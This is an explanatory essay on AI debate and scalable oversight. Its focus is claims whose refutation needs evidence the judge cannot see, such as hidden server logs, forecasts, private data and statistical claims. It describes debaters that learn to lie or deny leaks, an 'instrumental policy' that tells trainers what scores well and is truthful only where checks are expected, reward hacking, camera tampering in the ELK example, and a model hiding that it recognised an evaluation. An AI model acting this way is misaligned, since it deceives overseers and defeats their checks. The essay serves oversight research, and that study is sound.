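# Claims whose refutation needs evidence the judge cannot see or obtain

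## How AI debate is meant to expose a false claim, and which claims escape it

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a human or a smaller model, picks the winner. The judge's decision is also the training signal. It rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so over many rounds both systems learn whatever wins. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep human feedback useful when the work becomes too difficult for people to judge on their own.

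Irving, Christiano and Amodei first proposed AI debate at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that a judge who could neither produce the right answer nor check it unaided might still recognise the error in a wrong answer once an opponent had pointed to it. This depends on the judge being able to test what the opponent points to. The judge often can, but for some claims the opponent can point to nothing that the judge can see.

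### From a large dispute to a small one

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may agree. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call that an empirical matter, which may hold in one setting and fail in another.

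"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument the two debaters chose, not every consideration about Alaska and Bali, but each debater had a strong reason to pick the point that most damaged the other's case.

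Counting prime numbers shows the narrowing more exactly. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob sees that the second count is wrong and points to the upper half. Alice must split again, say one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the range from 12 to 15. After two more rounds, Alice is committed to claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that the parts add up in each round and then test that one number. Since each round halves the range, a dispute about the primes below a million takes about twenty rounds.

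The same trick explains how much debate can settle in theory. A judge limited to polynomial time, meaning time bounded by some fixed power of the question's length, can settle the problems in the class NP with the help of one AI system and no opponent. These are the problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that is easy to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to settle all of these problems.

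### What the last step assumes

All of that power depends on the judge being able to decide whether 15 is prime. According to the 2018 paper, debaters may reveal small parts of a question that is too large to show the judge, but debate works only if they cannot lie about those parts. In the paper's example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

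"AI safety via debate" tested the method in one experiment, where the debaters could select evidence but not falsify it. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the six pixels they chose to reveal. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not change a pixel's value. When the six pixels were random, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

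People at OpenAI also played an informal version with photographs of cats and dogs, described in the company's post *AI safety via debate* (2018). The debaters could tell the judge anything, true or false, but each could also reveal one pixel, guaranteed genuine, over the whole debate. Honest players tended to win. These pixels were the judge's only evidence, but they discouraged lies about the whole picture, because a liar who misdescribed any part of it risked having the opponent reveal that part.

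The original theory gave the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed that assumption. In its basic protocol, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other names a single step as wrong, and the judge reads that step and the few earlier entries it depends on. The protocol uses cross-examination, which means questioning a separate copy of a debater that does not know how the debate continued. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, little more than solving the task takes, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

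Many steps in real work cannot be decided by a program, such as the claim in a literature review that "this study has a clear methodological flaw". The theory treats such a step as a query to an oracle, a black box that answers any question put to it. The oracle stands for human judgement, search results, sensor readings and the output of outside software. The debaters and the judge can all query it. When the query is about human judgement, the debaters predict what a human would say, while the judge has to ask actual people.

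Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a review of studies on caffeine and learning. One debater leaves a study out and states a probability of 3/4 that a human would find a clear flaw in it. When the opponent challenges this, the question goes to human raters, and the debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The number of such queries does not grow with the length of the review. However, the method requires that small errors in the oracle's probabilities not change the final result. An average over a population meets this condition, but whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, since one mistaken answer flips it.

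These theorems don't require the debaters to report the oracle's answers truthfully, because the judge can put a disputed query to the oracle directly. This assumption fails for private logs and future events, but newer work still makes it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read very little. If a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough: about twenty to identify the gate the opponent disputes, and three for that gate's claimed output and its two inputs. But when the disputed gate is at the edge of the circuit, its inputs are bits of the original question, and the judge looks those up. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater for certain computations, such as those whose result holds despite a few wrong oracle answers, but it keeps the oracle.

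The examples in this literature also tend to end with a question the judge can easily check. In the slides that accompany the 2024 paper, a dispute over whether a debater can break a cryptographic function ends when the judge runs the debater's code and it fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an argument over a large code change that narrows to which version of a software library the production system uses. A human can look that up in a minute, but only with access to the production system.

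### A log the judge cannot open

Suppose an AI agent has worked overnight on a company's customer records, and the question is whether it leaked any of them. Both debaters have read the server's log, but the judge has not and never will. One debater says that an entry at 02:14 shows a file going to an outside address. The other says that there is no such entry. The dispute is now about a single log entry and cannot be narrowed further, but the judge has no way to check whether that entry exists.

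Bayes' rule shows what the judge can learn from such an exchange. The odds of a leak after hearing the speeches equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

P(these speeches, if there was a leak) ÷ P(these speeches, if there was none).

Suppose the judge starts with a 20% chance of a leak, or odds of 1 to 4. If the accuser would describe an entry at 02:14 whatever the log contains, and the other debater would deny it whatever the log contains, their speeches are equally likely with or without a leak. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4. More rounds of the same speeches would not change this, and neither would a cleverer judge. If the speeches were three times as likely when there had been a leak, the odds would rise to 3 to 4, or about 43%. The debate gives the judge evidence only if the debaters behave differently in the two cases, so eloquence that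 is equally available in both should not change the odds.

The debaters would behave the same in both cases because their reward depends only on the verdict, and the verdict depends only on what the judge hears. A speech that wins when the log entry exists is just as convincing when it doesn't. A judge who can't get past a 20% probability of a leak will sensibly rule "no leak" every time, which rewards the debater who lied in the one case in five where there was a leak. Debaters trained on such verdicts learn to deny leaks. OpenAI listed among debate's limits that humans may be poor judges even of very simple disputed facts, but this problem is different because the judge in the log case makes no mistake.

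The ratio of exactly 1 is an assumption of the example. Anything that makes a lie about the log harder to sustain than the truth will change the ratio, and much of the disagreement about these claims is over how much it can change.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves a similar result while studying whether an AI system can convince a verifier that its output is correct and still keep the underlying data secret. The proof uses a table of random bits with one row for every possible secret, and the claim to verify is that some row contains only zeros. It compares two cases. In the first, no such row exists. In the second, a single row is all zeros, and the table is otherwise the same. A cheating prover in the first case can send exactly the messages that an honest prover would send in the second. A verifier who never reads the decisive row therefore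 sees the same thing and makes the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Any protocol that gets the answer right must lead the verifier to read that row, which reveals the secret. Applied to the log, the argument implies that a judge who may not look at the decisive entry cannot be right both when the entry is there and when it is not.

Chiesa and colleagues also describe a remedy in which the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the answer is genuine without asking the oracle again. In the log case, the server would sign each entry as it wrote it, and the accuser could produce the signed entry from 02:14. Someone outside the debate would have to hold the signing key and keep it safe. The signatures would also have to cover the log as a whole, or at least the number of entries, because a debater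 can withhold an entry without forging anything.

### Four kinds of claim

The hidden log is one case among several. Evidence can be missing for quite different reasons, and four kinds of claim illustrate them.

A forecast that a certain company will default on its debt before the end of 2028 can only be settled by evidence that does not exist yet. Debaters can argue about the balance sheet, and the judge may be able to check every figure they cite, but those figures are compatible with either outcome.

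With private data, the evidence exists and one side holds it. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know whether the conclusion is right but should not read the records. Their other example is a drug candidate whose structure is a trade secret. A prospective partner could test a sample in a laboratory, but could also use it to work out the structure. In both cases the judge is deliberately kept from the evidence, because examining it would reveal what is meant to stay private.

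A negative existence claim is a claim that no item of some kind exists. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a claim that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. A critic can win the debate by finding a single conflict, such as one speaker booked in two rooms at ten o'clock, which is easy to check. But the search may be too large to finish, so a critic could find nothing either because the schedule has no conflicts or because the search stopped early. Zhang and colleagues accept a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim no matter how the AI system answers. Checking one of the schedule's requirements at random meets that standard but can provide only weak evidence. With 500 requirements and one conflict, a single check has a 1 in 500 chance of finding the conflict.

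Statistical claims pose another difficulty because the evidence that would refute them is an aggregate. If someone claims that a drug lowers blood pressure by five points on average, one patient whose pressure went up doesn't refute the claim. For a fixed set of records, the halving method from the prime number example still works. The claimant states the average for each half, the critic picks the half that is wrong, and they repeat this until the claimant has committed to a false value for one patient. Irving and colleagues point out that the judge must understand how the debaters define each subset, and that the debaters must compute the averages for all of them. The judge must also be able to see the last patient's record, which brings back the problem of private data. If the claim is about patients in general, beyond those in the records, halving cannot narrow it to a single patient.

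Randomness can also let a false claim escape. Irving and colleagues consider a simulation in which each step is partly random. A dishonest debater could choose the random part of every step so that each step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. The critic then has no false step to point to.

These kinds of claims overlap in practice. For example, when a hospital uses its own files to predict that its infection rate will fall next year, the prediction is both a forecast and a statistical claim, and it rests on private data.

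### Whether the critic has the refutation

An honest critic, the party who argues truthfully against a false claim, may have the refutation but be unable to show it to the judge, or may not have it at all. These two situations call for different remedies.

The log is an example of the first situation, because the honest debater has read the entry but can only assert that it is there. The debater needs a way to get the evidence to the judge, such as a signature or a trusted person who opens the file. If only the claimant had read the log, a signature would not help the critic, who would have no entry to present. The critic would have to win the right to inspect the log or to make the claimant produce it. Chiesa and colleagues encounter the same distinction when they define privacy for debate. If both debaters hold the secret, either can send it to the judge, so there is no privacy to protect.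 If only the claimant holds it, their impossibility result applies.

A critic can only suspect that a forecast about 2028 is false, because nobody has seen 2028. The same is nearly always true of a claim that something does not exist, since a critic who had found a counterexample could show it. An exception is a critic who knows that an argument contains a flaw somewhere but cannot locate it. For statistical claims, what the critic knows depends on the data they have. A critic with the full data set may know that an average is wrong but have no short way to prove it, while a critic with a handful of cases can only suspect it.

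The 2018 paper proposes that the judge should reward debaters who lack a refutation for admitting ignorance, provided that they argue successfully that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, "nobody can know" would beat every answer. Even with it, the paper concedes, the judge must still strike a balance, since debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nothing is certain. And when the judge cannot see the evidence, the judge cannot easily tell whether a critic's ignorance is justified or the critic did not look very hard.

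### Consultancy and proper scoring rules

Arguments about these claims repeatedly use consultancy as a baseline for measuring whether the critic adds anything. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single expert whom nobody opposes. The judge sees two possible answers, and the experimenters assign the expert to argue for the right or the wrong one with a 50% chance of each. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, where one person also deals with one system that may be unreliable.

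Consultancy with assigned answers is a rather easy baseline to beat because half the consultants must defend a falsehood, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) observe in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They therefore also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used the open form with recent models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Those judges could see the whole problem and the proposed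 answer. In the log case, the judge cannot check the critic's statement, so the second condition is not met.

The type of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debates about scientific and technological discoveries made human judges more accurate, but weaker language models acting as judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

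The other idea is a way to pay for honesty about uncertainty. A proper scoring rule is a payment for stated probabilities under which a person does best, on average, by stating what they actually believe; *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews the mathematics. The best-known example goes back to Glenn Brier in 1950. In the form that *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) gives, a forecaster states a probability q, and the score is

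S(q, y) = 1 − (y − q)²,

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecaster whose real belief is p, the expected score works out as 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)². Only the last term depends on what the forecaster says, and it vanishes when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects 0.79. Saying 90% lowers that to 0.75, and claiming certainty lowers it to 0.70.

Some reasonable-looking payment rules lack this property. If a forecaster who states a probability q receives q when the event happens and 1 − q when it does not, someone who believes the event is 70% likely expects 0.58 for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A debate with a winner and a loser can also encourage exaggeration, because a debater gains nothing by conceding that the other side is 30% likely to be right unless the judge gives credit for it.

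Scoring rules also keep the judge's impressions out of the reward, since the event decides the score, not persuasion. But someone must eventually supply the value of y. For the company's debt, that value will be available by the end of 2028, perhaps long after the training run in which the reward was needed, and for a log that nobody will ever open, it will never be available.

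## The view that no judge of answers alone can reach these claims

Scoring rules fail for the unopened log because nobody ever supplies the value of y. Some researchers conclude more broadly that a judge who sees only what AI systems say can reward only answers that look right, and that a capable enough system will learn to give such answers whether or not they are right. On this view, better questioning does not solve the problem, and the judge needs another kind of evidence, which is most likely to be found inside the model.

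### What the debate researchers left out

The people developing debate identified part of this limit themselves. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates with humans in place of AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, the other defended a wrong one, and a judge who found the physics confusing had ten minutes to choose. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

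*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* lists what Barnes, Christiano and colleagues looked for in a test question. One requirement was that the debaters should know the answer because they understand the problem, not only because they have seen what happens. The team had trouble with a question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys. Videos show what the slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. The team did not expect debate to work where a debater's whole case is "I don't know why this is the case but I have empirical evidence".

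The team used this rule to choose questions but did not test it by comparing the two kinds of question. The slinky is also a mild case, since a debater who could play the video would win at once. The difficulty is greater when the evidence is ten thousand observations, none of them decisive. A loan officer with thirty years' experience may be right to distrust an applicant and still have nothing to show a colleague except a good track record.

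*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, later made the exclusion part of a general hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in logic or computation. The other is to learn from data and generalize, as when someone recognises a pattern. Debate is built for the first, because an opponent can attack a step. In a reply to a reader, one author described a physicist who has solved many problems and feels that one way of setting up a new problem will get messy while another will stay clean. That feeling is evidence, but the judge cannot inspect it, and the author thought debate probably works poorly for this kind of knowledge.

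Most expertise mixes the two. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write out, in reasonable time, an argument that justifies that confidence and that a layperson can verify at every step. They had hoped debate would at least work for every answer supported by such an argument, however long, but their experiments cast doubt on that too, because dishonest debaters could build long arguments whose flaw nobody could locate. They thought researchers could either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without verifying each conclusion by debate.

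### Inaccessible information

Christiano explained in 2020 why the second course is hard. He calls information accessible if a trainer can get it in one of two ways.

The first route is to check the claim directly against other information that is already accessible. Anyone can check a prediction of what Alice will say by listening to her, but nobody can check a claim about what she is thinking. Randomized experiments extend this route to claims about what Alice would do, but only in conditions that an experimenter can create. Claims can be checked to different degrees, but for simplicity Christiano asks only whether the trainer could test the claim even once during training. By that standard, a server log is accessible if an auditor might open it, but not if nobody ever will.

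The second route is transfer. A model that has learned to predict the next minute, hour and day may also be right about the next month. If it works by simulating the physics accurately, for instance, the simulation can run for longer, and the trainer gets the monthly forecast without having checked any monthly forecasts. Christiano calls this sort of transfer "dicey" and says he does not know whether long-range predictions are accessible. Anyone who relies on training with already resolved forecasts is betting that long-range predictions are accessible.

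Accessible information is the smallest set closed under these two routes. In other words, a trainer starts with what can be checked, adds whatever further checking or transfer yields, and continues until nothing new comes in. Everything left over is inaccessible. Christiano's candidates come in pairs:

| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What a bank statement shows | How much money the customer really has |
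| What appears on a computer screen | Whether someone has compromised the computer |
| Whether a person is coughing | What the person's immune system is doing |
| How senators will vote | Which alliances and agreements lie behind the votes |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a component has damage that is hard to observe |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether the argument is correct |

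In most rows, the item on the right helps predict the item on the left, so a model can pick up inaccessible knowledge from training on accessible facts alone. A model that predicts senators' votes well probably represents their alliances in some form. But its training didn't require it to describe those alliances in words, and getting it to do so takes an additional mechanism. The problem in the last row is specific to debate, where the judge's verdict shows only that an argument was convincing.

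Christiano expects people who ask AI systems only about things they can check to lose out to AI systems that use the facts people cannot check. He compares these people to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Such a company would sacrifice what it did not measure, including the maintainability of its code, its customers' goodwill and its standing with regulators.

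### Why a pleasing answer scores as well as an honest one

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020) imagines a world that has machine learning but has not discovered Newton's mechanics. Its astronomers train a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' positions very well. They would also like it to explain how the planets move. They can reward it for accurate predictions and for short, plausible explanations, but not for true explanations, because they do not know the laws. Rewarding its explanations therefore trains the model to write what the astronomers find plausible.

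Christiano's general argument compares two policies that a trained model might follow. The honest policy translates what the model has worked out into an answer. The other, which he calls the instrumental policy, gives whatever answer will score best. Let L(x, y) be the loss, or penalty, that training assigns to answer y on question x. The instrumental policy is then

I(x) = the answer y that makes L(x, y) smallest,

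and for every question x it follows that L(x, I(x)) ≤ L(x, H(x)), where H is the honest policy. Designing a better L does not reverse the inequality, because the instrumental policy adapts to whatever L the trainer picks. The argument does need the model to predict its own score accurately. A weak model could not do this, but Christiano expects a model of roughly human ability to manage it.

In a training set of 1,000 questions, the trainer might be able to check 900. The honest and instrumental policies both answer those 900 correctly. On the other 100, the trainer marks answers for plausibility and consistency. If the truth happens to look slightly wrong on five of them, the honest policy scores lower than the instrumental policy on those five. If the trainer marks so carefully that the truth never looks wrong, the two policies score the same, and training favors neither. Spot checks among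 the 900 will never expose the instrumental policy, because it answers truthfully wherever it predicts a check.

When the honest and instrumental policies score equally, the outcome depends on which one the learning process finds more easily. The instrumental policy may have the shorter description, since it only swaps the question "is Alice happy?" for "which answer will the trainer like best?", while the honest policy needs machinery to put Alice's state of mind into words. But the instrumental policy takes more computation, because it works out the truth and then what to say. Christiano thinks a trainer might exploit that extra computation, but he is reluctant to give up the usual preference for simple models, which is part of what makes machine learning work. He also considers requiring two models that cannot communicate to agree on a story, in the hope that the truth is the easiest thing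 to agree on, but he doubts this would succeed.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns the argument into a research problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and choosing a sequence whose footage looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows it. A model that predicts the faked footage correctly must in some sense have registered the tampering, so the researchers want to train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions about what really happened.

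People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand. On these scenes, a "direct translator", which translates the model's internal representation of events into human terms, gives the same answers as a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so the two have identical training loss. They diverge only when the tampering is too sophisticated for a person to notice, which is when the answer matters. If the human labels contain a mistake, training favours the simulator, which reproduces the mistake. Extra cameras might help in practice, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that does not depend on having more sensors than the AI can fool.

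Under the researchers' strict rules, a training method fails if anyone can describe one coherent case, however unlikely, in which it might produce the human simulator. Many proposals have failed under these rules, which shows that no one has a method guaranteed to avoid that outcome. These failures provide little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator, and the researchers themselves saw no sign in 2021 that the problem was insurmountable.

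Christiano concluded that debate probably could not be a scalable solution on its own. He concluded the same about amplification, his own proposal, in which people break a hard question into parts, get AI help with each part, and train a model on the combined result. He argued that sooner or later there would be knowledge that neither process brings out. He still thought amplification was the best concrete plan available, and he knew of no other approach that did better on this problem. He called the argument informal and saw a reasonable chance that a solution lies in one of its gaps.

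### Replies to the argument

Flint accepts the argument. Machine learning defines a large space of possible programs, sets up a test, and searches for a program that passes. Engineers design most other things, from microwaves to railways, by understanding how the parts work. Flint concludes that if no test of outputs can establish honesty, people have to look inside the system or design it so that they understand it from the start. Christiano replied that in AI, search currently outperforms design by a wide margin. He hoped that AI systems might one day do the designing, but thought it better to prepare for a world in which search remains dominant.

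One reader of Flint's essay, who works on hand-written learning algorithms that people can follow, pointed out that such a system becomes opaque as soon as it learns. Once it has read a book, it holds knowledge that no designer put there. This is a serious problem for design as a remedy, since the claims at issue mostly concern what a system has learned. Another reader questioned whether the planetary model would contain Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted the sky quite well without them. If it did not, an honest policy would have no laws to report, and a plausible explanation would be made up even though the predictions were good.

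Rohin Shah, who reviewed Christiano's argument in his *Alignment Newsletter*, was more hopeful about transfer. He noted that one common idea for supervising AI, approximating what a person would say after thinking for a very long time, is a bet that human reasoning stays reliable far beyond its usual length. If that bet is sound, AI reasoning may well transfer too, and the main remaining danger is that AI systems will apply it to goals people do not share. Shah's reply helps more with a forecast about a company's debt, which long reflection might improve, than with a claim about what the server recorded at 02:14, which reflection will not reveal.

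The most damaging objection seems to be about what counts as accessible. A commenter asked why Christiano includes information obtained by transfer, when the simplest model that gets the checkable questions right might be following the instrumental policy on the others. Christiano answered that he meant correct transfer, so a model that puts Neptune's weight at 100 kg has not made Neptune's weight accessible. The commenter replied that this helps the trainer very little, because without some independent guarantee a trainer cannot tell correct transfer from incorrect transfer and so has no reason to trust either. That reply seems right, and it leaves direct checking as the only method a cautious trainer can rely on, which makes the view more pessimistic than Christiano's version.

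### When the pieces still need judgement

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, reach a similar conclusion from a practical question. AI companies may hand more and more safety research to AI agents, which would then help to estimate the chance that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. Researchers can't settle this by putting the new model in a position to do serious harm and watching, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on models deliberately made to misbehave, and then judge how far the results apply to the new model.

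Debate and amplification are meant to make such judgements easier by splitting them up, but some of the pieces are hard in the same way as the whole. For example, one piece might be to judge how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately flawed model apply to the new model. Experts could read the whole experiment and still disagree, because they have all the evidence but no way to tell how much weight to give it. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing methods assume one person can judge each piece correctly. They grant that splitting still helps if every piece is easier than the original task, but leave open how often that is true.

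Combining the evidence is a separate problem. Ten papers might each report a result that is twice as likely if the new model is safe as if it is scheming. If the results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a judge who began at even odds should now be 99.9% confident that the model is safe. If all ten depend on one questionable theory of how models behave, together they may be little stronger evidence than a single paper, and the judge's confidence should be nearer 67%. The mistake is in treating the papers as independent, so an honest critic has no error to point to in any individual paper. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument and has no good method for handling such dependence.

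Bowkis and colleagues also consider relying on generalization. A lab might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. But the agent learns only about behaviour on the existing tests, so the training is no better than those tests. A lab that cannot evaluate the real task also cannot measure whether the skill carried over, which is the same objection the commenter raised to Christiano. The researchers offer arguments but no experiments of their own, and suggest testing agents on research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends, where the experimenters know the right answer.

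### Reading the model instead

If a judge cannot tell an honest policy from an instrumental one by its answers, it might be able to do so by examining the computation that produces them. Christiano listed this as one possible response and thought that even a crude understanding of the computation could be enough. Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, has made useful progress but has not yet provided what this approach requires.

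At each step a language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to put these into words using two copies of the model. One copy, V, turns an activation *a* into a written description. The other, R, reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the gap between *a* and R(V(*a*)), so a description scores well if it carries enough information to recover the activation.

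During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being evaluated but had not said so. The researchers backed up the audit findings with independent methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than the baselines.

The method avoids one part of Christiano's problem because the score does not depend on whether a person likes the description, but it still lacks ground truth. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plainer account of the work, explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate. The method checks reconstruction instead. In principle, the two copies could settle on wording that rebuilds the numbers well but misleads a human reader,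 because the training objective does not rule this out. The independent confirmation in the audit is therefore more persuasive than the reconstruction score.

A narrower tool is the probe, a small classifier that looks for one particular pattern in a model's activations. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task) and probes that detect it as it happens. Probes usually learn from examples that people have labelled, so a probe for lies about hidden logs would need cases in which someone had opened the log. Its users would then have to hope that the signal looked the same in cases where nobody had. This approach again depends on transfer, although a signal inside the model may be harder to fake than an answer.

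In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly, because models' written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved over the past year from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

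A full account of a model's workings would answer the argument most completely, but both teams have turned away from that goal. They are building something closer to the crude understanding that Christiano hoped might be enough. Nobody has yet shown that such an understanding can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator in a case people cannot check some other way.

Even a perfect reading of a model's activations would reveal only what the model has inferred. This could settle the question of the overnight leak, because both debaters have read the log and their activations might show whether they had registered an entry at 02:14. For a claim that some code has no flaw, it would show whether the model had detected a flaw, but not whether one exists. For the company's debt, it would replace a slanted forecast with the model's actual estimate, which could still be wrong.

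## The view that rules of argument can make up for missing evidence

Courts regularly decide what happened in places the judge never saw. They rely on rules about who must speak, who may question whom, and what follows when somebody refuses to answer. Some researchers hope that similar rules can help a judge of AI debates. One kind of rule makes a liar commit to a story early, so that later statements can contradict it. The other counts silence against a party who could have produced evidence but didn't. Both are meant to move the likelihood ratio in the log example away from 1 by making what the debaters say depend on what the log contains.

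### Making the liar commit

The simplest commitment is for the liar to name the false answer in advance. When Irving and colleagues dropped that requirement from their handwritten-digit experiment, the liar could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit. The honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% when the judge saw six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% when the judge saw four.

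A dishonest debater has more room to mislead with words than with numbers. In the physics debates run by Barnes and colleagues, one dishonest debater argued that when a large air bubble escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. The debater switched between these meanings depending on which claim the opponent attacked. The opponent had only 250 characters per argument and struggled to explain the switch to a judge who already found the physics confusing.

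The team's remedy was cross-examination. In the iceberg case it works like this:

1. The dishonest debater writes its argument, and the system keeps a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air.
3. The copy answers without knowing which claim the honest debater will attack.
4. If the answer is "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it is "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If different copies answer differently, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

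The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes almost none of the judge's time. A debater can ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team had its players rewind the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent and replay it with that answer fixed.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate's reach from PSPACE, the limit of the original game, to NEXP, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. A problem is in NEXP if its "yes" answers have a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so a question that fits on one page could have a proof too long for any judge to read or any debater to quote.

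Suppose a liar reports a false result for a computation of 2ⁿ steps, and the computer's memory at each step is too large to show the judge. In ordinary debate, the liar can describe the memory at the halfway point so vaguely that neither half of the computation looks wrong. Under cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the liar taken at the start for any single bit of the memory at any step. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes it out. Since the record ends in a false result, at least one step must be wrong. The honest debater steers the dispute to that step, and the judge reads only the few bits involved.

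If the liar now changes one of those bits to make the step correct, the honest debater shows the judge what a copy said before the dispute narrowed. Even if a copy gives its usual answer only 60% of the time, the probability that it gives that answer at least once in ten tries is above 99.9%.

This argument assumes that each debater can predict the other. To find the wrong step among 2ⁿ steps, the honest debater has to know what the copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption by making the two debaters instances of the same system, so that each knows everything the other knows. When only the claimant has read a log, the critic lacks some of the claimant's knowledge and doesn't know which question would damage the claim.

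The assumption also complicates training. A liar does best if its own copies can predict its answers but its opponent cannot, and the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players think alike and partners must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on it. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no stable combination of strategies on which training could settle. The NEXP result therefore describes what an ideal honest debater could win, but gives little assurance that training would produce one. The research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists cross-examination among the debate protocols that still need theoretical work.

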